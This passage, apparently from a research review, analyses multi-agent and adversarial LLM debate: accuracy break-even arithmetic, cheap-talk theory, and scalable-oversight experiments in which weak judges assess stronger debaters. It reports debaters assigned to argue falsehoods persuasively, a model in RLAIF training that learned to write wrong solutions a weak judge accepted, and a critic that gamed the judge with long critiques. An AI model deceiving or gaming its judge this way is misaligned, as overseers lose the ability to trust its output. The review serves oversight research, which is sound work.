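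Forced objections hurt right answers more than they help wrong ones, because any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while a change to a wrong answer helps only if the negative agent finds the correct one. When the first answer to a four-option question is wrong, picking at random among the other three would succeed a third of the time. On a GSM-Hard problem, whose answer can be any number, guessing would almost never succeed. This may partly explain why adversarial debate lost 13 points on GSM-Hard and only 4 on ARC-Challenge.

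### How many answers a debate must repair

As with peer debate, accuracy stays the same when $c/h = p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of opening answers that are right, $h$ is the share of right answers that the debate makes wrong, and $c$ is the share of wrong answers that it corrects.

Li and colleagues did not report how many answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so the next table is only an illustration. It shows how many right answers the debates must have lost at a given rate of repair, if their opening answers were as accurate as the single model's.

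| | GSM-Hard | ARC-Challenge | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 61.7% | 86.9% | 84.1% |
| Accuracy after debate | 48.4% | 82.5% | 78.7% |
| Right answers lost if no wrong answer was repaired | 22% | 5% | 7% |
| Right answers lost if 20% of wrong ones were repaired | 34% | 8% | 10% |
| Right answers lost if 50% of wrong ones were repaired | 53% | 13% | 16% |
| Ratio $c/h$ needed to break even | 1.6 | 6.6 | 5.3 |

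On GSM-Hard, the debates must have changed at least 22% of the right answers to wrong ones, and more if they corrected any wrong answers. On ARC-Challenge, debate would have to be 6.6 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to change a right one to a wrong one, or accuracy would fall. For example, a debate that changed 10% of the right answers to wrong ones would need to correct 66% of the wrong answers to keep accuracy the same.

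The same arithmetic shows how good the judge has to be. Suppose that whenever one side is right, the judge picks that side with probability $j$. Suppose also that the negative agent finds the right answer to a share $g$ of the questions that the affirmative agent gets wrong. Then $h = 1-j$ and $c = gj$, and debate helps only if

$$\frac{g\,j}{1-j} > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

With a perfect opponent, $g$ is 1 and the condition becomes $j > p$. The judge then has to choose correctly between two arguments more often than the model answers correctly alone. If the opponent finds only half of the missing answers, the judge needs to be right about 76% of the time on GSM-Hard and 93% on ARC-Challenge.

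These rates aren't impossible, since choosing between two answers is often easier than producing one. But a 7B model would have to reach them while reading an argument written to make a wrong answer look right.

### Two studies that found gains

In *iMAD*, Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026) counted answer flips under Liang and colleagues' debate design. The design beat a single step-by-step answer on all six datasets they tested, three of which include images. The table gives results for the three text-only datasets, with flip rates calculated from the published shares.

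| | GSM8K | MedQA, medical exams | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 71.3% | 76.6% | 86.8% |
| Accuracy after debate | 76.4% | 81.9% | 89.5% |
| Right answers lost ($h$) | 19.6% | 8.6% | 4.8% |
| Wrong answers repaired ($c$) | 66.6% | 50.9% | 52.3% |
| Ratio $c/h$ | 3.4 | 5.9 | 10.8 |
| Ratio needed to break even | 2.5 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

These debates corrected at least half of the wrong answers on each benchmark. On GSM8K, however, they also made almost a fifth of the right answers wrong, and the gain depended on the single model's unusually low score. A model that gets 86.8% on MMLU would normally score much higher on GSM8K than this one did. GPT-4o-mini scored 80.7% on MMLU and 93.6% on GSM8K in Zhang, Cui and colleagues' tests. Something other than poor reasoning probably lowered the single model's GSM8K score, perhaps answers that the grading program couldn't parse. The gain from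 debate would then include corrections of mistakes that weren't reasoning errors. Debate also used four to six times as many tokens as the single answer, so extra computation could explain part of the gains on the other benchmarks.

On MMLU, 89% of debates didn't change whether the answer was correct. Fan and colleagues therefore start a debate only when it looks likely to help. A single agent first answers the question and then argues for an alternative. A small classifier then determines whether to start a debate, based on the agent's stated confidence and 41 features of the text, such as hedging words. This reduced token use by up to 92%. It also limits how often debate replaces a right answer with a wrong one, because answers that skip the debate can't be overturned.

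The second study, *Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), tested Liang and colleagues' design with Claude 3.5 in every role and then with Pixtral Large, an open-weight model. Of its three benchmarks, GPQA is text only and the other two include images.

| Model | GPQA (448 questions) | MathVision (190) | RealWorldQA (437) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 alone | 44.4 | 30.5 | 63.6 |
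| Claude 3.5, adversarial debate | 54.2 | 38.4 | 63.4 |
| Pixtral alone | 43.1 | 32.1 | 70.3 |
| Pixtral, adversarial debate | 44.6 | 31.1 | 62.2 |

Claude's gain on GPQA is 44 questions, far more than chance would produce. It fits the break-even condition because Claude alone got only 44.4% of the questions right. At that accuracy, debate helps even if it is slightly more likely to spoil a right answer than to correct a wrong one. Pixtral's 8-point loss on RealWorldQA also fits, since 70% of its answers were right before debate.

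However, assigned disagreement may not be what helped Claude. A peer debate in which the agents used different reasoning methods but weren't assigned opposing sides reached 58.9% on GPQA. The adversarial design did better by nine questions on MathVision and worse on RealWorldQA.

Zhang, Kim and colleagues improved the adversarial design by choosing a model for each role on every question. Three models each drafted a contribution for every role, all three scored the drafts, and the model with the best-scoring draft took the role. This raised GPQA accuracy to 59.2%. Part of the gain may come from picking the best of three opening answers.

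The scoring of the negative role is somewhat questionable. In one published example, a draft got a low score because it agreed with the affirmative side. The low score was deserved because the affirmative answer was wrong, but when the affirmative answer is right, the same criterion favours whichever model argues best for a wrong answer.

### Competitive debate about errors

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, tested adversarial debate, which they call competitive debate, on a different task, deciding whether a GPT-4 response contains an error. The benchmark, RealMistake, has 140 responses for each of three jobs: writing maths problems to a specification, checking claims against evidence, and classifying questions as answerable or not. About 62% of the responses contain an error. One debater argued that there was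 an error and the other that there wasn't, and the first debater's model also served as judge.

Their main measure is the F2 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision $P$ is the share of flagged responses that really contain an error, and recall $R$ is the share of erroneous responses that get flagged. The formula is

$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P + R}$$

F2 gives recall more weight than precision. A detector with 60% precision and 90% recall scores 81.8 out of 100, while one with the figures reversed scores 64.3. This weighting makes sense when missing an error is worse than raising a false alarm.

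Competitive debate scored below the stronger of its two models in all six pairs tested. In the paper's main table, the losses were about 2, 18, 25, 26, 48 and 57 F2 points. The paper also reports losses of 14 to 45 points on four of the six pairs, which doesn't match the table. In ten repeated runs with four of the pairs, the losses ranged from 10 to 38 points. The exact size of the loss is therefore uncertain, but debate scored lower in every reported comparison.

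These scores make the debates look worse than they were, because a detector can get a high F2 by flagging almost everything. When 62% of responses contain an error, a detector that flags every response has a recall of 100%, a precision of 62% and an F2 of about 89. No model or debate in the main table averaged that much. A method can therefore score lower just because it flagged fewer responses, even if it was no worse at telling good responses from bad ones.

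The next table shows how many responses each method flagged, calculated from the published F1 and F2 scores. It covers GPT-4o-mini debating Llama-3.1-70B on the two tasks where the scores are consistent with the benchmark's stated number of errors. The calculation assumes that every response got a verdict.

| Method | Flagged, out of 280 | Errors found, out of 174 | False alarms | Right verdicts |
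|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 236 | 153 | 83 | 176 (62.9%) |
| Competitive debate | 128 | 88 | 40 | 154 (55.0%) |
| Peer debate | 247 | 160 | 87 | 179 (63.9%) |
| Collaborative debate | 255 | 165 | 90 | 181 (64.6%) |
| Flagging every response | 280 | 174 | 106 | 174 (62.1%) |

Competitive debate also had lower ordinary accuracy, but the gap was only 8 points, compared with 26 points in average F2 score. Debate mainly made the judge more lenient, and the number of flagged responses fell by almost half. One debater defended every response, even those that both models had thought were wrong, so the judge always heard an argument against flagging. The other methods flagged nearly every response and were barely more accurate than a program that flags them all.

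Chen and colleagues also examined the transcripts and found that competitive debaters often misread the task's requirements in a way that helped their side, and made overconfident claims, such as calling a response "fundamentally flawed". An independent rater found that competitive debates contained more claims contradicted by the source material than the other designs did.

Some judges were less affected by this than others. Debates between GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B averaged an F2 of 56.4 with GPT-4o-mini as judge and 80.2 with Llama. Extra rounds lowered the scores further.

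### The cheap-talk argument

Chen and colleagues explain these failures with the economic concept of cheap talk, which is communication a sender can make without giving anything up. A sender with something to gain can therefore say whatever helps. Adversarial debaters are in this position because each tries to win the judge's verdict whether or not its side is right.

Their model follows a judge who reasons perfectly from probabilities. The judge begins with some odds that the response contains an error, based on the two models' opening answers. Each argument then changes the odds, depending on how much more likely it would be if there really were an error. On a logarithmic scale the effects add up:

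$$\Lambda = \Lambda_0 + \ell_A + \ell_B, \qquad \ell_i = \log \frac{P(m_i \mid \text{error})}{P(m_i \mid \text{no error})}$$

Here $\Lambda_0$ is the logarithm of the starting odds and $m_i$ is the argument from debater $i$. Suppose the odds of an error start at 3 to 1, a 75% chance. An argument that is twice as likely when there is an error as when there is not raises them to 6 to 1, or 86%. But a debater that argues only to win will argue just as confidently when there is no error. Its argument is equally likely either way, so its log-likelihood ratio is zero and the odds should stay at 3 to 1.

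If both debaters argue like this, the judge's best response is to ignore them. And if the judge ignores them, neither debater gains anything by becoming more informative. Economists call this stable outcome a babbling equilibrium. Chen and colleagues prove that, in the worst stable outcome, an ideal judge's error rate after the debate equals the rate before it:

$$V_{\text{competitive}} = R(X_0)$$

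where $X_0$ stands for the opening answers and $R(X_0)$ is the lowest error rate that a judge can achieve from them alone.

The theorem describes the worst case. Other stable outcomes can be informative, and the paper cites two earlier studies in which competitive debate helped judges. The theorem also can't explain why debate made results worse, since an ideal judge who ignores empty arguments is no less accurate than before. Real judges cause the harm by treating confidence as evidence. In the example, a judge who lets an empty argument double the odds becomes more certain for no good reason.

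The paper also proves that collaborative debate is at least as good as competitive debate, but this result depends heavily on the definitions. The proof compares the best stable outcome of collaborative debate with the worst stable outcome of competitive debate. It also assumes that collaborative debaters have the goal of helping the judge learn the truth. Experiments are needed to test whether a prompt can give a language model that goal.

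### Debaters who share a goal

In the collaborative design, each debater still defends an assigned verdict but is also told to look for tests that would settle the question, adopt the other side's valid points, admit one way its own argument might fail, and state its confidence. A program checks that quotations match the source text exactly.

The two versions also differ in when the models debate, which may matter as much as the wording. Competitive debate takes place every time, but collaborative debate takes place only when the two models' opening verdicts differ, so the models never have to attack an answer they both believe. When Chen and colleagues added this rule to competitive debate, its scores rose. But they stayed below those of collaborative debate for every pair of models, even when the collaborative version ran without the rule, so the wording must have some effect too.

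In a test with two copies of GPT-4o-mini, collaborative debate averaged an F2 of 80.9, competitive debate 61.2 and the model alone 82.2. Changing the prompts and the rule for starting a debate avoided most of the loss in F2, but debate between copies still did no better than the model alone. With two different models of similar ability, collaborative debate beat the better one by 2.1 to 2.6 F2 points over ten runs. Part of this small gain could come from flagging more responses.

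The maths results give little reason to prefer either kind of debate. The table compares the accuracy, in per cent, of Qwen2.5-7B alone with that of debates between it and Llama-3.1-8B, using the same number of calls.

| Method | GSM8K: 4 calls | 8 calls | 16 calls | AIME 2024: 4 calls | 8 calls | 16 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B alone | 90.4 | 91.4 | 90.8 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
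| Collaborative debate | 90.0 | 90.2 | 90.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Peer debate | 88.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Competitive debate | 88.4 | 47.4 | 56.4 | 16.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Collaborative debate never beat the single model on GSM8K. On AIME, it led by two problems out of 30 at 16 calls and trailed by one problem at the two smaller budgets. Competitive debate had the best AIME score at four calls, but only by one problem.

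Competitive debate's GSM8K score fell from 88.4% to 47.4% when the budget doubled. This drop is much harder to dismiss, though it is also suspiciously large. Misleading arguments may explain some of it, but long transcripts can also lead to answers that are cut off or unreadable, as happened in several of the peer debate studies.

### Whether forced opposition persuades the other debater

An adversarial debate can fail because the judge believes a bad argument or because a debater gives up a good answer. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) offers evidence on the second possibility. Three newer models, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, debated in pairs on 50 survey questions about political and social issues. After each turn, a model reported how much it agreed with its partner's message and which answer it now held.

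In one experiment, Qian took existing debates and instructed one model, without showing its partner the instruction, to oppose the central conclusion of the message it was answering. The table compares how the partner responded in 300 such cases with how it responded at the same points in the original debates.

| Partner's reaction | Original debate | Forced opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Reported strong agreement | 50.0% | 6.3% |
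| Reported leaning towards disagreement | 25.7% | 76.0% |
| Chose a different answer | 6.4% | 7.7% |

The instruction produced a lot of stated disagreement but hardly changed the answers. Qian did find a weaker effect in Qwen3.8-27B, whose endorsement of its own earlier reasoning fell by 1.2 points after a forced argument and by 0.5 after an ordinary one, on a scale from 1 to 7. Inkling's endorsement barely changed.

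The tone of the instructions had a similar effect in the main experiment, where models could choose whether to disagree. With friendly instructions, they reported strong agreement in 71–96% of replies, depending on the team. With instructions to test the other side's position and avoid easy agreement, the share fell to 10–19%. Over complete debates, the models still kept their original answers in more than 92% of comparisons.

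If models behave the same way on questions with right answers, a forced objection lowers accuracy mainly by misleading the judge. The debater with the right answer would usually keep it, but the judge would see two agents firmly disagreeing and have little way of knowing that a prompt had told one of them to object. Survey questions are a weak test of this, though. Qian couldn't measure accuracy because the questions have no correct answers, and a model may defend an opinion more stubbornly than a calculation in which someone claims to have found a mistake.

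## Adversarial debate when the judge cannot see the evidence

Adversarial debate has worked best when the debaters have read something the judge hasn't. A judge who reads such a debate is usually more accurate than one who guesses or hears from a single adviser, but the debaters could often have answered more accurately by themselves. These experiments test how to supervise a model that one can't fully trust, rather than how to get the most accurate answer from it.

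### The original proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two agents answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, agents trained to win should learn to tell the truth.

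A short debate can settle a claim that the judge can't check in full. Suppose Alice says there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million, when there are really 78,498. She also has to give a count for each half of the range, and if her two counts add up to 78,500, at least one of them is wrong. Bob points to a wrong half, Alice splits that half in the same way, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and check whether that number is prime.

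Unlike Li and colleagues' workflow, this proposal doesn't force either agent to argue for a falsehood, because both may give the same answer. In their experiment, however, Irving and colleagues assigned one agent to lie so they could test whether the honest agent would win.

Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits that the debaters could see and the judge could not. The judge, a small image classifier, named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. In the debate, an honest player and a liar each named a digit, then took turns revealing pixels to the judge, three each. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images, where a win required beating all nine possible lies. Its win rate fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to one digit in advance. Part of the gain over random pixels probably came from showing the judge well-chosen ones. The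 liar could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake them, and Irving and colleagues argue that debate works only if the revealed evidence can't be a lie.

### Questions about a hidden story

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens in place of the images. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read a story and debated in three rounds, one arguing for the right answer to a question and the other for a plausible wrong one. A program compared their quotations with the story and marked exact matches as verified. The judge saw the question, both answers and the debate, and was told to trust only verified quotations.

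The main baseline was consultancy, which Khan and colleagues took from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). In consultancy, a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can ask questions. The table shows judge accuracy in per cent.

| What the judge had | Model as judge | People as judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48 | 60 |
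| One adviser (consultancy) | 54 | 78 |
| Debate | 76 | 88 |
| The whole story | 92.5 | at least 89 |

A judge who always believed the adviser would score 50% in consultancy. The model scored 54%, so it accepted the adviser's answer only 8 percentage points more often when the answer was right than when it was wrong. For people the difference was 56 points, but they were still more accurate with debate than with consultancy, whether or not they could question the debaters.

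Debate seems to help mainly by bringing out evidence. When people misjudged a consultancy, the most common reason (74% of cases) was that they couldn't get a dishonest adviser to reveal the key passage. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to quote it. The most common problem in misjudged debates (67%) was that the honest debater chose poor quotations.

In a further test with a model as judge, accuracy was highest when the debaters could only quote, lower when they could also argue, and lowest when they could argue but not quote. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments because they make the debate more natural.

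When arguments were selected for persuasiveness, judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. This suggests that debate could become a better method of supervision as debaters improve. But these models had been trained to be honest, and they sometimes conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. They conceded less often when the wrong answer was plausible, but a model more willing to deceive might be harder to beat.

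### The same method without hidden evidence

Khan and colleagues also tried debate on ten ordinary benchmarks, including MMLU, with GPT-4 as both debaters and judge. Debate did worse than the best single-model method on nine of them. GPT-4 debaters didn't help a weaker judge, Claude 2, either.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) made a broader comparison across nine tasks, each with 128 questions and two possible answers per question. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. Five tasks used text questions with nothing hidden, covering maths problems solved in code, logic, science and general knowledge. The last used images that everyone could see. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters in every task. The table compares how each judge did with a debate and when answering alone without the article.

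| Judge | Hidden article | Text questions, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | no better | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better | better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | better | no clear difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | better | worse |

Every judge did best when it could read the article. Debate is therefore a substitute for evidence that the judge can't see or use, and a poor one if the judge could have read the evidence.

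When the judge could see all the evidence, its mistakes often came from its own reasoning. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 logic questions that Gemini Pro 1.5 misjudged, and 11 of the failures came from its own logical errors. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw correctly, but the judge didn't use that information.

Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks, but Kenton and colleagues warn that consultancy is a weak baseline because the adviser has to defend a wrong answer half the time. They therefore also looked at cases where the adviser argued for the answer it would have chosen. In the matching version of debate, one debater defended its own choice and the other had to oppose it, much as in Li and colleagues' adversarial design. Judges rejected wrong choices much more reliably after a debate than after hearing the adviser, but they also rejected more right ones. On the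 hidden-article tasks, where the chosen answer was right 88% of the time, judges were more accurate with the adviser than with debate.

### Why hidden evidence changes the result

These findings agree with the losses on ordinary benchmarks, because the designs differ in several ways that matter.

The judge's starting accuracy is probably the most important factor. Without the story, Khan and colleagues' model judge was right 48% of the time, no better than guessing, so a misleading argument could do little damage. Li and colleagues' model answered 87% of ARC-Challenge questions correctly by itself. Picking the right side of a debate 76% of the time is much better than the first model's starting accuracy but well below the second's.

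In the hidden-story experiments, one debater also always defends the right answer, whereas in Li and colleagues' workflow both sides can be wrong. Researchers need the answer key to guarantee a right side on questions with many possible answers, but not when the debaters argue for and against a claim that is either true or false, since one of them must be right.

Finally, both debaters hold the evidence, and a program checks what they quote. The cheap-talk argument assumes that debaters can say anything without penalty, but they can't invent a verified quotation. In a maths debate with no such check, the judge has to assess each argument with the same ability it would have used to solve the problem. Khan and colleagues' test of debates without quotations suggests that this difference matters, but none of these experiments tests every difference separately.

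### Claims on which people already have opinions

Judges outside a laboratory often start with an opinion. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on 121 true-or-false claims about COVID-19. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on the disease and 34 sceptics as judges. Two copies of GPT-4o, with access to reference sources, argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the judges could ask questions. In consultancy, one copy argued for a randomly assigned side. The table shows the judges' accuracy before and after, in per cent.

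| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The gain is much smaller than in the hidden-story experiments. This makes sense because these judges started above chance and the debaters were arguing about a topic they knew something about. The paper's headline figure of 15.2% for mainstream judges is the gap between their final scores in debate and in consultancy.

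That gap arises entirely because mainstream judges changed from a right answer to a wrong one less often after a debate (8.6% of verdicts) than after a consultancy (22.9%). About 15.5% of their verdicts changed from wrong to right under either method. For sceptics, the difference between the final scores was not statistically significant.

Models judged the debates about as well as people did. GPT-4o scored 69.8% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.7%. When GPT-4o played individual participants, with their backgrounds and beliefs, it scored 77.3%, or 78.5% if the debaters also knew whom it was playing. Rahman and colleagues compared these scores with those from consultancy, so it is unclear how well the models would have judged the claims without help.

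### Stronger debaters and model judges

Newer experiments use much stronger debaters. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. The debaters had more general knowledge than the judges but no hidden text. The table shows the judges' accuracy, in per cent, at choosing between two statements before and after a debate.

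| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |

The results broadly fit the idea that the effect of debate depends on how much the judge already knows. People knew little about the topics and improved, while most of the models already knew the answers and had little to gain. Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant.

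The 16-point gain for people is weaker evidence than it appears. Of 92 people, 38 answered correctly at first and 53 afterwards, and 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing. The debate group also started 10 points below the consultancy group, so some of its gain may be recovery from an unlucky start. Consultancy left accuracy almost unchanged, at 48.8%, but the two groups' final scores differ by little more than one standard error.

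Debate doesn't always help a model that starts with low accuracy, either. Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold a true or a false general belief about each topic, which lowered their starting accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, but made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for conditions under which debate helps even when nothing is hidden from the judge. A strong model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, and a critic was free to agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker judge then decided whether it was correct. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages its scores on right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

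Adding a critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less of its own checking when it had a critic. Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairs, so they treat these conditions for a critic to help as a hypothesis.

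Further rebuttals added nothing to the gain from the critic's opening statement. The successful version is therefore closer to the critique step of reflection than to adversarial debate, because the critic may agree and needs to speak only once. Weak judges may also do better with less conflict. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a format in which two advisers work through their disagreement step by step. With the weakest judge, the collaborative format outperformed debate by an average of 6.3%, but with two stronger judges it did worse by 3.7% and 2.8%.

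### Training models to debate

The debaters discussed so far were only prompted to argue. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to win debates about long texts. This made judges more accurate, but training a single adviser to persuade them did not.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) used debate to train a model on competition maths. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) usually rewards a model when a judge model approves its solution. With a weaker judge, the model in training soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic, rewarded when the judge rejected the solution, largely prevented this. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6%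 without it, compared with 77.3% when an answer key provided the reward.

The critic could also exploit the judge. In early trials it learned to write ever longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limiting each critique to 150 words fixed this, but it left less room for detailed objections. The accuracy figures are for solutions the model produces alone, in a single call, after debate has improved it in training.
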